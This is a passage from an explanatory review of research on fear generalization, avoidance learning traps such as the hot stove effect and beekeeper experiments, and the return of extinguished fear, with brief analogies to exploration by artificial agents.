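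In that study, anxious participants also responded more strongly to the stimuli farthest from the CS+. The 2018 formula would predict this. At the average online width, a shock passes 77% of its effect to a shape 0.5 away on the spikiness scale, and an 11% wider spread raises that to 81%. A wider spread makes almost no difference for a close lookalike, which already receives nearly all of the effect. But the newer study measured expectations of harm and did not test whether anxious people also avoided the distant stimuli more.

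Other recent work also treats perception as something to measure in each person. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* (2023) argues that researchers should study learning, perception and generalization together, because different processes can produce the same gradient. *The probabilistic and dynamic nature of perception in human generalization behavior* (2025) describes a model that uses perceptual judgements from every trial. In this model, the similarity between two stimuli can change over time and differ between people.

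Evidence from patients is less consistent. Some studies have found flatter fear gradients in people with panic disorder and generalized anxiety disorder. But *gradients of fear* also describes a study of generalized anxiety disorder in which patients and healthy volunteers had equivalent gradients in pupil size, expectation of shock and several brain regions. The patients' gradients were flatter only in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to inhibit fear.

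### When fear does not lead to avoidance

A person can feel uneasy about a husky and still walk past it. *Maladaptive behavioral consequences of conditioned fear-generalization* (van Meurs, Wiggert and colleagues, 2014) used a computer game to measure unease and avoidance separately. The player is a farmer who has to get from a tool shed to a garden to harvest crops. The short road guarantees a harvest but risks an electric shock. The long road has no shocks, but birds eat the crops 75% of the time.

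A ring on the screen signaled whether the short road was dangerous. For half of the players, the largest ring meant a shock and the smallest meant safety, and for the others the meanings were reversed. Six rings of intermediate size never came with a shock, and van Meurs and colleagues grouped them into three levels of similarity to the danger ring. On some trials, the farmer took the short road automatically while the experimenters measured the player's startle by how strongly the player blinked at a burst of noise. On other trials, the player chose the road.

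Among 44 healthy students, startle was higher for the two levels most similar to the danger ring than for the safe ring, but avoidance was higher only for the most similar level. At the middle level, players were on average somewhat afraid but still took the short road. This makes sense if players decide whether to avoid by weighing the chance of a shock against a lost harvest, because a small increase in fear can raise startle without being enough to change the decision.

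Players whose startle spread more tended to avoid more. The correlation was 0.49 for the closest rings and 0.39 for the middle ones, so differences in startle accounted for about 24% and 15% of the variation in avoidance. Expectations of shock were also related to avoidance at all three levels. The remaining variation could come from measurement error, a general tendency to avoid, or how much each player cared about the harvest. Players earned no money for the harvest, only a small animation and the satisfaction of playing well.

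People in this experiment who said that they distracted themselves from unpleasant feelings or suppressed them took the long road less often when it was unnecessary. Van Meurs and colleagues interpret this as protection against avoidance. Ball and Gunaydin suggest that a general tendency to avoid may explain the link, but such a tendency would seem to predict a positive correlation rather than a negative one.

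Fear also spreads more widely when the harm is worse. Dunsmoor, Kroes and colleagues (2017) paired a tone with a mild unpleasant stimulus for one group and an intense one for another, then played new tones to both. The groups learned to fear the original tone equally, but the group with the intense stimulus sweated in response to a wider range of new tones. This fits Nesse's smoke detector principle.

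Avoidance can spread to similar stimuli even when people learn it from instructions or by watching someone else, rather than by trial and error. Cameron, Schlund and Dymond (2015), in *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, first taught 54 volunteers to fear a circle of a particular size. They then told one group that a mouse click would prevent the shock, and showed the other a film of someone doing it. The two groups had similar generalization gradients across circles of other sizes, in how often they clicked and how much they expected a shock.

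### Whether avoiding makes the danger harder to recognize

Moutoussis and colleagues argued that avoidance can preserve a false belief but cannot strengthen it. Their argument assumes the person still remembers accurately what the danger looked like. Someone who never goes near an Alsatian may gradually forget the details and start to mistake other large dogs for Alsatians. *The Effect of Avoidance Behavior on Generalization of Threat-Expectancy* (Vandael, Zaman and Vervliet, 2025) tested this idea with 46 volunteers, mostly students.

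A shape on the screen signalled that a lamp would light up in a certain shade of orange, and an unpleasant electrical stimulus followed. Half of the volunteers could then click on the shape to cancel both the lamp and the stimulus, and they did so on all ten trials. The other half saw the lamp each time with a sign that no stimulus would follow. Neither group received the stimulus during these trials, but only the second kept seeing the colour that had preceded it. Everyone then saw the original colours and five new ones. For each colour, they rated how likely the stimulus was and said whether they had seen that colour before.

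Avoiding did not change how far the expectation of harm spread on average, which was the main effect tested. However, avoiders recognized 51% of the new colours as new, compared with 64% in the other group, and were slightly more likely to identify a colour as the dangerous one. They expected harm more strongly than the other group when they thought a colour was the dangerous one and less strongly when they thought it was new, so the groups' averages were the same.

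The evidence that avoidance makes memory less precise is weak. Avoiders and the comparison group differed only slightly in how often they identified a colour as dangerous, and the difference was only just statistically significant. When volunteers later tried to recreate the original colours, avoiders were less accurate for the safe colour too, although both groups had seen it equally often. The avoiders also differed from the comparison group in two ways, since they acted to prevent the harm and saw the dangerous colour less.

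Avoiding something could itself increase fear, if people conclude from their own behaviour that it is dangerous. Vandael and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which taking a precaution against a safe cue made people expect more harm from it. If so, avoidance can sometimes strengthen a false belief, which the argument from Bayes' rule does not allow for.

### Training people to notice differences

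Therapists who treat post-traumatic stress disorder sometimes teach patients to look for differences between a reminder and the original danger. One patient had survived a head-on crash at night, and bright lights against a dark background brought back memories of it. In therapy, the patient looked at various lights in the dark and focused on how they differed from the headlights seen before the crash.

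Lommen, Duta and colleagues (2017), in *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli*, tested whether practice at telling stimuli apart reduces avoidance of harmless ones in 80 healthy volunteers. Half of them saw 30 pairs of figures and said whether the two differed in shape, in colour or not at all, then heard a sound indicating whether they were right. The control group saw similar figures one at a time and matched them to words. Everyone then learned that triangles at one end of a scale from white to black led to a shock and those at the other end did not. In the final test, they could press the space bar to prevent a possible shock when they saw a safe triangle or one of six greys in between.

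The analysis covered the 66 volunteers who had learned which triangles were dangerous. Those with discrimination training avoided the greys less, especially those closer to the safe end. In the fitted model, a typical volunteer had about a 50% chance of avoiding a grey in the middle of the scale without the training and about a 21% chance with it. For the greys most like the dangerous triangles, the chance was above 90% with or without the training. The 21% estimate is very uncertain, and the difference in shape between the two avoidance curves was only just statistically significant.

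In training, the volunteers learned only that small differences in colour could matter, not which greys were safe. A resemblance to danger may therefore come to influence people less without a safe encounter with each lookalike. Other training studies give this idea some support. Lommen and colleagues describe an experiment by Ginat-Frolich and colleagues in which practice at spotting small differences reduced the risk people reported for lookalikes, but not their startle. Herzog, Andreatta and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Generalization of Conditioned Fear*, report that such training works better with feedback and fear-relevant material. Developers of language models use a related method, covered in a later section, when they train models on harmless and harmful requests that look alike.

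Yet the trained volunteers in the experiment by Lommen and colleagues expected a shock from the greys just as much as the control group did. If training had made them better at telling dangerous stimuli from similar ones, their expectations should have changed too. They may instead have become more willing to risk a shock, which would also have the largest effect on the uncertain greys in the middle. But pressing the space bar had no penalty, so they had no obvious reason to take that risk. A group more willing to take risks would also press less often for the dangerous triangles, but volunteers could not avoid those during the test, so this prediction was not tested.

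## Learning traps: a wrong rule that avoidance keeps from being tested

A learner may also avoid too much because it has settled on the wrong rule about what is dangerous. Someone may decide that all large dogs bite, when only those guarding a yard do. They then avoid large dogs in the park too, and never find out that those are harmless. Psychologists call this a learning trap, a false belief that persists because it stops the learner from making the observations that would correct it.

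### The hot stove effect

A single unlucky experience can create a learning trap. Jerker Denrell and James March described this in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. Learners tend to repeat what turned out well and avoid what turned out badly. They therefore discover that they have overrated something when they try it again, but if they underrate something, they avoid it and the mistake remains.

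Suppose a learner can choose between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays +5 or −3 with equal chance. The risky option is better because it pays +1 on average. The learner tries it once, then keeps choosing it as long as its average payoff so far is above 0. The first three trials have five possible histories.

| Payoffs from the risky option | Share of learners | Estimate | Next choice |
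|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 in 8 | −3 | safe |
| +5, −3, −3 | 1 in 8 | −0.33 | safe |
| +5, −3, +5 | 1 in 8 | +2.33 | risky |
| +5, +5, −3 | 1 in 8 | +2.33 | risky |
| +5, +5, +5 | 1 in 8 | +5 | risky |

Five learners in eight have stopped choosing the risky option, even though it is the better one. Their estimates of it won't change, because the safe option provides no information about the risky one. The other three overrate the risky option, but they will keep trying it, and their estimates will move towards +1 unless a run of losses makes them stop first. The average estimate across all learners is −0.33. It would have been exactly +1 if everyone had tried the risky option three times regardless of the results.

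These learners all calculated their averages correctly, and their bias comes only from when they stopped sampling. The foxes in Meacham and Bergstrom's model that gave up in good territory went wrong for the same reason.

People often reduce contact with something without avoiding it completely. A firm that has had bad luck with graduates of one university may still hire a few when it cannot find enough from elsewhere. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains in such cases. In one example, payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if negative.

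If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten later ones dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one later payoff dilutes them, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the final averages are too low overall. Their mean is −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative.

The general result depends on how much weight the first impression keeps. If the learner takes k samples at first and n more later, the first impression has the weight w = k/(k + n) in the final average, and

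expected final average = true mean + Cov(w, first average).

The covariance is negative if learners take fewer samples after a bad start, because w is then largest when the first average is low. This holds for any payoff distribution, and a similar result holds for a learner that updates with a constant learning rate, like the one in the first section. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more and disappears as the number of samples grows. A learner that took more samples after a bad start than after a good one would have the opposite bias.

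Denrell also considered learners who use Bayes' rule and therefore give less weight to small samples. Each learner faces an option whose true value comes from a bell curve around 0, and knows this. The learners' beliefs average 0, so there is no overall bias. But most learners end up rating their option below 0, although only half of the options are truly below 0. The share of these pessimists is 53.4% when the variance of the payoffs around an option's true value is 1, and 57.7% when it is 5. Their beliefs are mild because they rest on few samples. Only more samples would help the pessimists, because each belief is already the best one given the learner's evidence.

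### Bees that sting only with two features

Denrell cites good experimental support for the hot stove effect, but Rich and Gureckis (2015) note in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that the version with a single risky option has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. They studied a different version, in which luck plays no part and the learner mistakenly ignores a feature that matters.

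*The limits of learning* (2018) developed this version further. Participants are beekeepers who see one cartoon bee at a time and decide whether to approach it for honey. The bees have two or six legs, stripes or spots, single or double wings, and antennae or none, which makes 16 kinds. Only two of these features matter, and a bee is dangerous only if it has a particular combination of them, such as spots and antennae. Approaching a friendly bee earns 1 point, approaching a dangerous one loses 3, and avoiding a bee leaves the score unchanged. In the main condition, participants can find out whether a bee is friendly only by approaching it.

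The following table shows what different rules earn if a participant meets each kind of bee once.

| Rule | Friendly bees approached | Dangerous bees approached | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid bees with both spots and antennae | 12 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 12 |
| Avoid all bees with spots | 8 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 8 |
| Approach every bee | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), about 20% of participants learned the full rule, and about 45% settled on avoiding every bee with one of the two features. The remaining participants followed neither rule consistently. When participants also received feedback about the bees they avoided, most learned the full rule.

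Rich and Gureckis attribute the trap to selective attention. A participant who has been unlucky with a few spotted bees starts to look mainly at the spots. If they ignore the antennae, they can't tell which half of the spotted bees are dangerous. Approaching a spotted bee would then gain 1 point or lose 3 with equal chance, an average loss of 1, so avoiding them all is the right choice. The mistake is in how the participant groups the bees, and being less cautious would not correct it.

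In 2015 they had tested this explanation with a computer model of how people learn categories. The model fell into the trap only when it could narrow its attention and got feedback only on the bees it approached. It showed no lasting bias when it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees, whether or not it approached them. So the trap comes from which bees the learner has information about, rather than from having too little information overall.

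Being able to narrow its attention helped the model when it received feedback on every bee, because without selective attention it generalized too widely from the dangerous bees. An agent that receives feedback only on what it approaches therefore has to be more careful about discarding features than one that sees every outcome.

### Why the trap feels like success

Trapped participants and participants who have learned the full rule both get honey from every bee they approach and are never stung. Their predictions about those bees are always correct. The trapped participants also avoid some safe bees, but they get no feedback on the bees they avoid. Budiono and colleagues report that trapped participants were typically convinced they had mastered the task. The dogs that jumped promptly in the shuttle box also had no way to detect their mistake.

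In the first bee experiment, which they ran with 101 people in 2015, Rich and Gureckis also asked participants about their beliefs. Those who received feedback only after approaching thought on average that 35.8% of the hives were dangerous, compared with 28.2% among those who saw every outcome. The true figure was 25%. In the group with limited feedback, 22.9% named the right two features, compared with 40.4% in the other group. Both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

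The participants with limited feedback explored at first but stopped too early. In the first 16 trials they approached more bees than the other group did, apparently because approaching was the only way to learn.

Avoidance may also strengthen the false rule. Rich and Gureckis point to experiments suggesting that people who get no feedback sometimes remember an event as if the expected outcome had occurred. A participant who avoids a spotted bee might then count it as one more dangerous bee. This would be another exception to the argument by Moutoussis and colleagues that avoidance can preserve a false belief but not strengthen it.

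A trapped learner can also miss changes in its environment. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (2023), Lee, Li and colleagues changed which combination of features was dangerous partway through the game, without telling participants. For example, two-legged bees with single wings might become friendly while two-legged bees with double wings became dangerous. Of the 21 participants who were already avoiding all two-legged bees, or the equivalent in their version of the game, 19 kept the same rule to the end and none noticed the change. Among participants who had learned the full rule, 69% noticed.

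Participants who missed the change continued to forgo honey, but they were in no more danger than before because they already avoided the newly dangerous bees. Participants with the full rule discovered the change by getting stung. The overly broad rule protected people from a danger they did not know about, but it would not have done so if the danger had moved to the bees they still approached.

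### How early losses create the trap

*Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order of early experiences matters. Participants saw bees with three features, two of which were relevant, and the order of the first 24 bees differed between groups. One group met dangerous bees before seeing every safe combination of features, so a single feature seemed to explain all the stings. Another group saw every safe combination before the first dangerous bee, and a third saw the bees in random order. The table shows which rules participants, about 75 in each group, were using in a final test.

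| Feedback and early order | Full rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only after approach, random order | 48% | 21.3% |
| Only after approach, danger seen early | 40% | 42.7% |
| Only after approach, all safe kinds first | 54% | 28.9% |
| On every bee, random order | 72% | 5.3% |
| On every bee, danger seen early | 72% | 8% |
| On every bee, all safe kinds first | 83.8% | 3.7% |

When participants got feedback only after approaching, meeting dangerous bees early doubled the share who fell into the trap. Seeing all the safe kinds of bee first did not reliably prevent it. In a replication with more abstract pictures, seeing the safe kinds first reduced the use of one-feature rules but again did not increase the use of the full rule. Showing dangerous bees more often in another version did not help. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to narrow people's attention than to widen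 it.

A varied set of safe examples at the start of training may therefore not be enough for an agent that gets feedback only on what it approaches. Feedback on avoided options worked much better, and kept the share of trapped participants below 10% in every order. Even participants whose early experience favoured the wrong rule quickly corrected it. An agent could sometimes get such feedback without risk, for example from records of what happened to others or from a simulator.

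Available information does not always correct false beliefs. In discussion slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025), the economist Pedro Bordalo objects that useful information is often available, but people still explore too little because they overlook it. In the bee game, participants with full feedback were shown the outcome even when they avoided a bee. A person who avoids large dogs, by contrast, has to notice other people's uneventful walks and see them as relevant.

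### Attempts to free people from the trap

Rich and Gureckis expected people to fall into the trap less often if something kept them from focusing on one feature too soon. In their 2015 simulations, they gave each bee unique extra features or randomly hid one of its features. Both changes helped after 20 blocks of 16 trials, but did little or made things worse after four blocks. In 2018 they tested both changes with people, and also tried making the outcomes partly random. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, report that none of these changes helped people learn the full rule. Where fewer people used a one-feature rule, fewer also used the full rule, so the changes seem to have made the task harder in general.

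Li and colleagues had more success when they reversed the payoffs, so that only the special combination was friendly and gave 3 points, while all other bees took away 1. In a first experiment, 51.8% of participants who got feedback only after approaching learned the full rule. The odds that they would use it rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as with the original payoffs. In a second experiment, only 27.2% learned the full rule, compared with 17% to 28% under the original payoffs. The odds of using the full rule rather than a one-feature rule were still much higher with the reversed payoffs, but mainly because fewer people used a one-feature rule. Telling participants in advance how common dangerous bees were made no reliable difference by the final test.

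Li and colleagues suggest that losses make people pay more attention, but the reversed payoffs also change the kind of mistakes a one-feature rule produces. If only bees with both spots and antennae are friendly, a participant who approaches all spotted bees loses a point on half of them. The rule is still too simple, but its mistakes are now approaches to bees that should be avoided, so each one produces feedback. The hot stove effect would therefore predict fewer traps here even if losses had no special effect on attention. An agent might get the same benefit by starting with a rule that approaches too much and then narrowing it, as long as each mistake does little harm.

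Watching someone else can also show a trapped learner that a different rule is possible. In experiments by Budiono and colleagues, participants first played alone and then saw which bees a partner approached, but not what happened to the partner. A dangerous bee now took away 5 points. When participants played in pairs, only 7 trapped people had a partner who knew the full rule, and 1 of those 7 escaped. In the next experiment, the partner was a computer program, and about a third of 25 trapped participants learned the full rule, compared with none of the 19 who continued to play alone.

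Participants seem to have struggled mainly to work out what rule the partner was following. When the experimenters also told them the rule, 80% of those with a fully informed partner escaped. A partner with a different one-feature rule could also have helped, since someone who avoids all bees with antennae still approaches spotted bees without them. Fewer than 10% of trapped participants learned the full rule from watching such a partner, and just over 30% did when they were also told the partner's rule. More than 15% replaced their own rule with the partner's wrong one. Budiono and colleagues suggest that some people only copy rules whole, and that others ignore the partner because avoiding bees they know are friendly makes the partner seem incompetent.

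Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*. Nearly 40% of trapped participants learned the full rule after watching someone use it, while 93.3% of those who watched someone use the same one-feature rule they already held kept that rule. Unlike Budiono and colleagues, they found that watching someone use a different one-feature rule also helped. Their bees had three features instead of four, which may have made the other player's rule easier to work out.

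Watching someone with a one-feature rule did not mislead participants who already knew the full rule. But among participants who had not yet settled on a rule, 48% of those who watched someone with a one-feature rule adopted it. Watching others can therefore spread a trap as well as end it, much as films and instructions spread avoidance in the experiments of Cameron and colleagues. An agent could use another's choices as a hint about which avoided options to test, but it would still need to test them, or see the other's outcomes, to find out whether the hint was right.

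### The price of exploring at random

A common way to make an artificial agent explore is to have it occasionally choose an action at random. Suppose an agent's rule is to avoid all spotted bees, but it approaches one in ten of them at random. Eight of every 16 bees it meets are spotted, so it approaches an average of 0.8 spotted bees per 16 encounters. Half of these approaches end in a sting. With a payoff of 1 for no sting and −3 for a sting, the average approach loses 1 point.

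These tests may not even correct the rule. If the agent ignores antennae, it learns only that approaching a spotted bee loses 1 point on average, which confirms that it should avoid them. To correct the rule, it has to notice that only the spotted bees with antennae sting. An agent that remembered the features of the bees that had stung it could instead deliberately approach a spotted bee without antennae. One success would show that spots alone do not make a bee dangerous.

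Random exploration becomes much worse as the harm grows. Learning the full rule earns the agent 4 extra points for every 16 bees. If a sting took away 1,000 points instead of 3, a single sting would cancel the benefit of the better rule over the next 4,000 bees. With random tests, the agent would be stung once on average before meeting its first friendly spotted bee. If it keeps exploring at the same rate after learning the full rule, it will also keep approaching bees it knows to be dangerous.

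Children show a milder form of this trade-off. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used a similar game and found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure better, although exploring can lead to greater losses. Losing a few points in a game is worth it to learn a better rule. When one mistake could be disastrous, an agent needs to choose its tests by weighing what they could reveal against how much harm they could do. The methods in a later section try to do this.

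## Why extinguished fear returns, and gradual extinction in rats

Suppose a learner approaches what it has been avoiding, and nothing bad happens. Under the update rule from the first section, a few such encounters bring the estimated value back to zero and leave no trace of the bite. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of conditioning since 1972, treats extinction the same way. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) points out that such models imply an animal's fear at a later test can be no greater than it was at the end of extinction, but in experiments it often is.

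### How extinguished fear comes back

*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews four ways in which an extinguished response can return. One of them, spontaneous recovery, was discovered by Pavlov and requires only the passage of time. *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* (Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, 2006) describes rats whose extinction trials came 4 minutes apart. Their extinguished response came back after a 16-minute wait. Rats that had their extinction trials 16 minutes apart showed no recovery after the same wait. Bouton argues that time is part of the context in which an animal learns, so a long enough pause puts the animal in a new situation. However, switching from 16-minute gaps to a 4-minute gap did not bring the response back, so a change in timing is not always enough.

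Renewal is the return of extinguished fear outside the place where it was extinguished. Bouton and Dale Swartzentruber gave rats eight conditioning trials in one box and 84 extinction trials in another. The rats stopped showing fear after about 20 extinction trials, but became afraid again when they returned to the first box. Fear can also return, though less strongly, in a third box where neither conditioning nor extinction took place. People show a similar effect. In one experiment, students who feared spiders became less distressed after a session with a tarantula, either in a room or on a patio. A week later, about 30% of the lost distress returned if they met the spider in the other place, compared with 7.5% in the same place.

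Reinstatement happens when the animal receives the shock again without the tone. Bouton found that this brings back fear of the tone only if the shock occurs in the box where the test takes place. Another of his experiments suggests that general nervousness in the box doesn't explain this. It compared a partly extinguished signal with one that rats feared equally little because they had been only weakly conditioned to it. Making the box dangerous increased fear of the extinguished signal, for which the rats still had a stronger underlying fear, but had no effect on fear of the other signal.

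The fourth effect is rapid reacquisition, in which an animal relearns an extinguished response faster than it would learn a new one. Rabbits that had learned to blink at a signal, and then had the response extinguished, needed less training to blink at it again than rabbits that had never met the signal. The evidence for this effect is less consistent, because relearning a fear can also be slower than learning it the first time, especially after many extinction trials. Bouton suggests that recent trials are part of the context. If shocks used to come in runs, a new shock is a sign that another run has begun, whereas a long series of trials without shock keeps the extinction memory active.

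### An exception to the rule

Bouton concludes that extinction usually adds a second memory without removing the first. The tone then has two meanings, like an ambiguous word, and the context determines which one the animal retrieves. Presenting a brief cue from the extinction sessions again just before the test reduces both spontaneous recovery and renewal, which supports this view. The cue adds no new evidence that the tone is safe, so it presumably reminds the animal of extinction.

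Extinction depends more on context than the original fear does. Fear learned in one box transfers almost completely to another, while extinction transfers poorly. Bouton attributes this to the order of learning. Animals seem to treat the first thing they learn about a signal as a general rule, and the second as an exception that holds only in certain circumstances.

Keeping the first memory is useful when the danger may come back. Suppose a neighbour's dog bites only in spring, when she has puppies. A visitor who unlearned the danger each winter would have to be bitten again every spring to relearn it, while one with memories of both danger and safety would only have to recognize which situation applies. Treating safety as the exception also fits Nesse's smoke detector principle. The drawback is that the fear can return even when the danger has gone for good.

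The return of fear does not prove that the original memory is fully intact. Renewed fear is usually weaker than the fear of animals that have had no extinction, so some unlearning may also occur. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* proposes a simpler alternative, in which the extinction context itself comes to suppress fear and this effect decays with time. If so, spontaneous recovery should be smaller when the test is outside the extinction context, a prediction the paper describes as untested. Bouton and colleagues object to this kind of explanation for renewal, because renewal can occur even when tests find no sign that the extinction box suppresses fear or that the original box increases it.

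### Thinning out the shocks

If extinction adds a new memory because the shocks stop suddenly, stopping them gradually might lead the animal to revise the old one instead. Gershman and colleagues reasoned that the large prediction errors produced by a sudden stop drive learning, but that the animal also takes them as evidence that it is in a new situation. Smaller or rarer errors might still drive learning without creating a separate memory.

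They tested this with rats that first heard a 20-second tone three times, with a foot shock at the end of each tone. The next day, each rat heard the tone 24 times in the same box, on one of three schedules.

| Schedule | Tones followed by shock |
|---|---|
| Standard | none |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 |
| Reversed | 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15 |

The gradual and reversed schedules contain the same number of shocks and differ only in the timing of one, which comes on trial 3 in the gradual schedule and trial 13 in the reversed one. This difference makes the shocks grow rarer in the gradual schedule and more frequent in the reversed one. All three schedules end with nine tones without shocks so that every group could calm down before the tests.

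In the first experiment, 47 rats waited 30 days and then heard the tone four times. In the second, 32 rats received two shocks without the tone a day after extinction and heard the tone the next day. The table shows the share of the tone's duration that the rats spent freezing.

| Test and schedule | End of extinction | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 days, standard | 24% | 28% |
| After 30 days, gradual | 30% | 22% |
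| After 30 days, reversed | 27% | 34% |
| After new shocks, standard | 13% | 54% |
| After new shocks, gradual | 26% | 32% |
| After new shocks, reversed | 23% | 56% |

Fear increased in the standard and reversed groups in both experiments. In the gradual group, it fell over the month and rose only slightly after the new shocks. So rats that had received five additional shocks ended up less afraid than rats that had received none, provided the shocks became rarer.

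In the test after 30 days, the gradual and standard groups differed by only 6 percentage points. The difference was much larger after new shocks. Part of the standard group's increase comes from its low starting point of 13%, but it also ended far above the gradual group.

The gradual schedule also had a short-term disadvantage. Rats in the first experiment were also tested one day after extinction, and those on the gradual and reversed schedules froze more than the standard group. In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) corrected an error in their analysis and found that fear had risen overnight in these two groups but not in the standard group. Someone comparing the schedules after a single day would have preferred standard extinction.

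Neither experiment tested whether the rats were still protected against real danger. In the second, no more shocks followed the new ones, so the rats faced no further danger. If the new shocks had marked the start of another series of tones paired with shocks, the standard group would have been better prepared.

### How a learner infers a new cause

The experiment is based on the theory of latent-cause inference. The rat observes tones and shocks but not the experimenter who controls them. According to the theory, it assumes that each trial has a latent (hidden) cause, and that each cause has its own tendency to produce tones and shocks. On each trial, it estimates whether a known cause or a new one is active. In standard extinction, the rat would be right to conclude that something has changed, because the experimenter has switched off the shock.

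Gershman's original model could not explain why the gradual and reversed schedules had different effects. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, developed a version that can. Before each trial, every cause has a prior weight:

weight of a known cause = Σ exp(−k × time since each of its trials) + b

weight of a new cause = α

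A cause that was active recently and often is therefore likely to be active again, and b keeps old causes from disappearing completely. The rat then multiplies each weight by the chance that this cause would produce what has just happened. It learns these chances with the update V ← V + η(x − V), where x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Song and colleagues set α to 0.2, b to 0.1 and the learning rate η to 0.2, or 0.4 when a shock occurs. A new cause starts with a 50% chance of producing a tone and a 5% chance of producing a shock.

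After three pairings of tone and shock, the conditioning cause has a 74% chance of producing a tone and a 79% chance of producing a shock. The following example assumes that the time-dependent part of this cause's prior weight has faded by the next day, leaving only b.

| First trial of extinction | Conditioning cause | New cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Weight after a tone without shock | 0.1 × 0.74 × 0.21 = 0.015 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
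| Weight after a tone with shock | 0.1 × 0.74 × 0.79 = 0.059 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

If no shock follows the tone, a new cause is the more likely explanation, with a probability of 0.095/(0.095 + 0.015), or 86%. If a shock follows the tone, as on the gradual schedule, the probability that the old cause is still active is 92%.

This first judgement affects everything the rat learns afterwards. Suppose that on the standard schedule it attributes all 24 quiet tones to the new cause. The old cause keeps its 79% chance of shock, because the rat updates only the cause it believes to be active. After a month, the time-dependent weights of both causes have faded, leaving each with a prior weight of 0.1, while a further, still unknown cause has a weight of 0.2. Spontaneous recovery follows, because when the tone sounds, the rat should expect a shock with a probability of 23%, up from almost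 zero at the end of extinction. A new shock would also bring fear back, because it would be evidence that the old cause is active again.

If the rat instead attributes all 24 trials of the gradual schedule to the old cause, the chance of shock under that cause falls from 79% to 7%. After a month, the rat puts the chance of a shock at 6%, and it has no dangerous cause left to return to.

The reversed schedule also begins with a shock, so the first trial cannot explain why it works less well. The difference depends on how well a single cause can account for the whole sequence. Because recent trials count most, the estimated chance of shock falls as shocks become rarer on the gradual schedule. On the reversed schedule, the shocks bunch together just before they stop, so the estimate is 70% when the nine quiet tones begin, compared with 55% on the gradual schedule. With these learning rates,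 the gradual sequence of shocks and quiet tones is about 2.4 times as probable as the reversed one under a single cause. If the rat assigns the shocks to one cause and the quiet tones to another, their order does not affect the sequence's probability.

The full model also accounts for the timing of trials. It assigns a higher probability to one cause after the gradual schedule and to two causes after the reversed one. Because the difference is small, Song and colleagues also assume that animals settle on the more likely explanation between sessions and discard the other. Without this assumption, the model predicts very little return of fear in the reversed group.

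The model shows only that latent causes could have produced these results. Song and colleagues added assumptions until the model reproduced the order of the three groups, and tuned its settings to the same data. The model still predicts no overall increase in fear for the reversed group, which became more afraid. It also predicts that fear keeps falling on the day after extinction in all three groups, but the corrected analysis shows a rise in two.

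Other experiments fit the model better. Rats that began standard extinction 10 minutes or an hour after conditioning later showed little or no return of fear, while those that began 24 or 72 hours later showed a strong return. In the model, the conditioning cause still has a high prior weight after a short delay, so the rat is more likely to revise it. The model also predicts that rats on the reversed schedule would show less fear if extinction, new shocks and the final test all took place on one day, because they would not yet have settled on two causes. Nobody had tested this prediction when the model appeared.

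### Weaker shocks, and tests with people

In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the shocks weaker instead of rarer. They conditioned rats with shocks of 0.8 milliamps, reduced the strength to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over three days, and then presented the tone alone. Across six experiments, the 46 rats in this condition showed clearly less spontaneous recovery than 47 rats that had standard extinction. Results were less consistent within single experiments, which had about eight rats per group. In some, the gradual reduction helped after new shocks but not after a delay, and in others it was the reverse.

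Kennedy and colleagues also tested whether weaker shocks would help in any order. Rats that received the same shocks in a scrambled order had as much fear after a new shock as rats on standard extinction. Cutting the shock straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamps did not help either. These results make it unlikely that gradual extinction worked merely by getting rats used to shocks, and support the idea that the change has to be gradual.

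But when the weakening shocks came in a different box from the original shocks, or three weeks after them, the rats recovered more fear than rats given standard extinction. The change of place or time may have led them to infer a new cause, so that the shocks taught them the new situation was dangerous too. This is a serious limitation for treating people, whose fears are often years old and began outside a clinic.

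Evidence from people is limited. In *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015) tested 31 volunteers, using pictures of a spider and a scorpion, with an air blast as the unpleasant event. Gradual extinction reduced the return of fear as measured by startle, but not as measured by skin conductance or by how much the volunteers expected the blast. *The effect of gradual extinction training* (2024) was meant to test renewal and rapid reacquisition, but could not because the gradual group still expected shocks when extinction ended.

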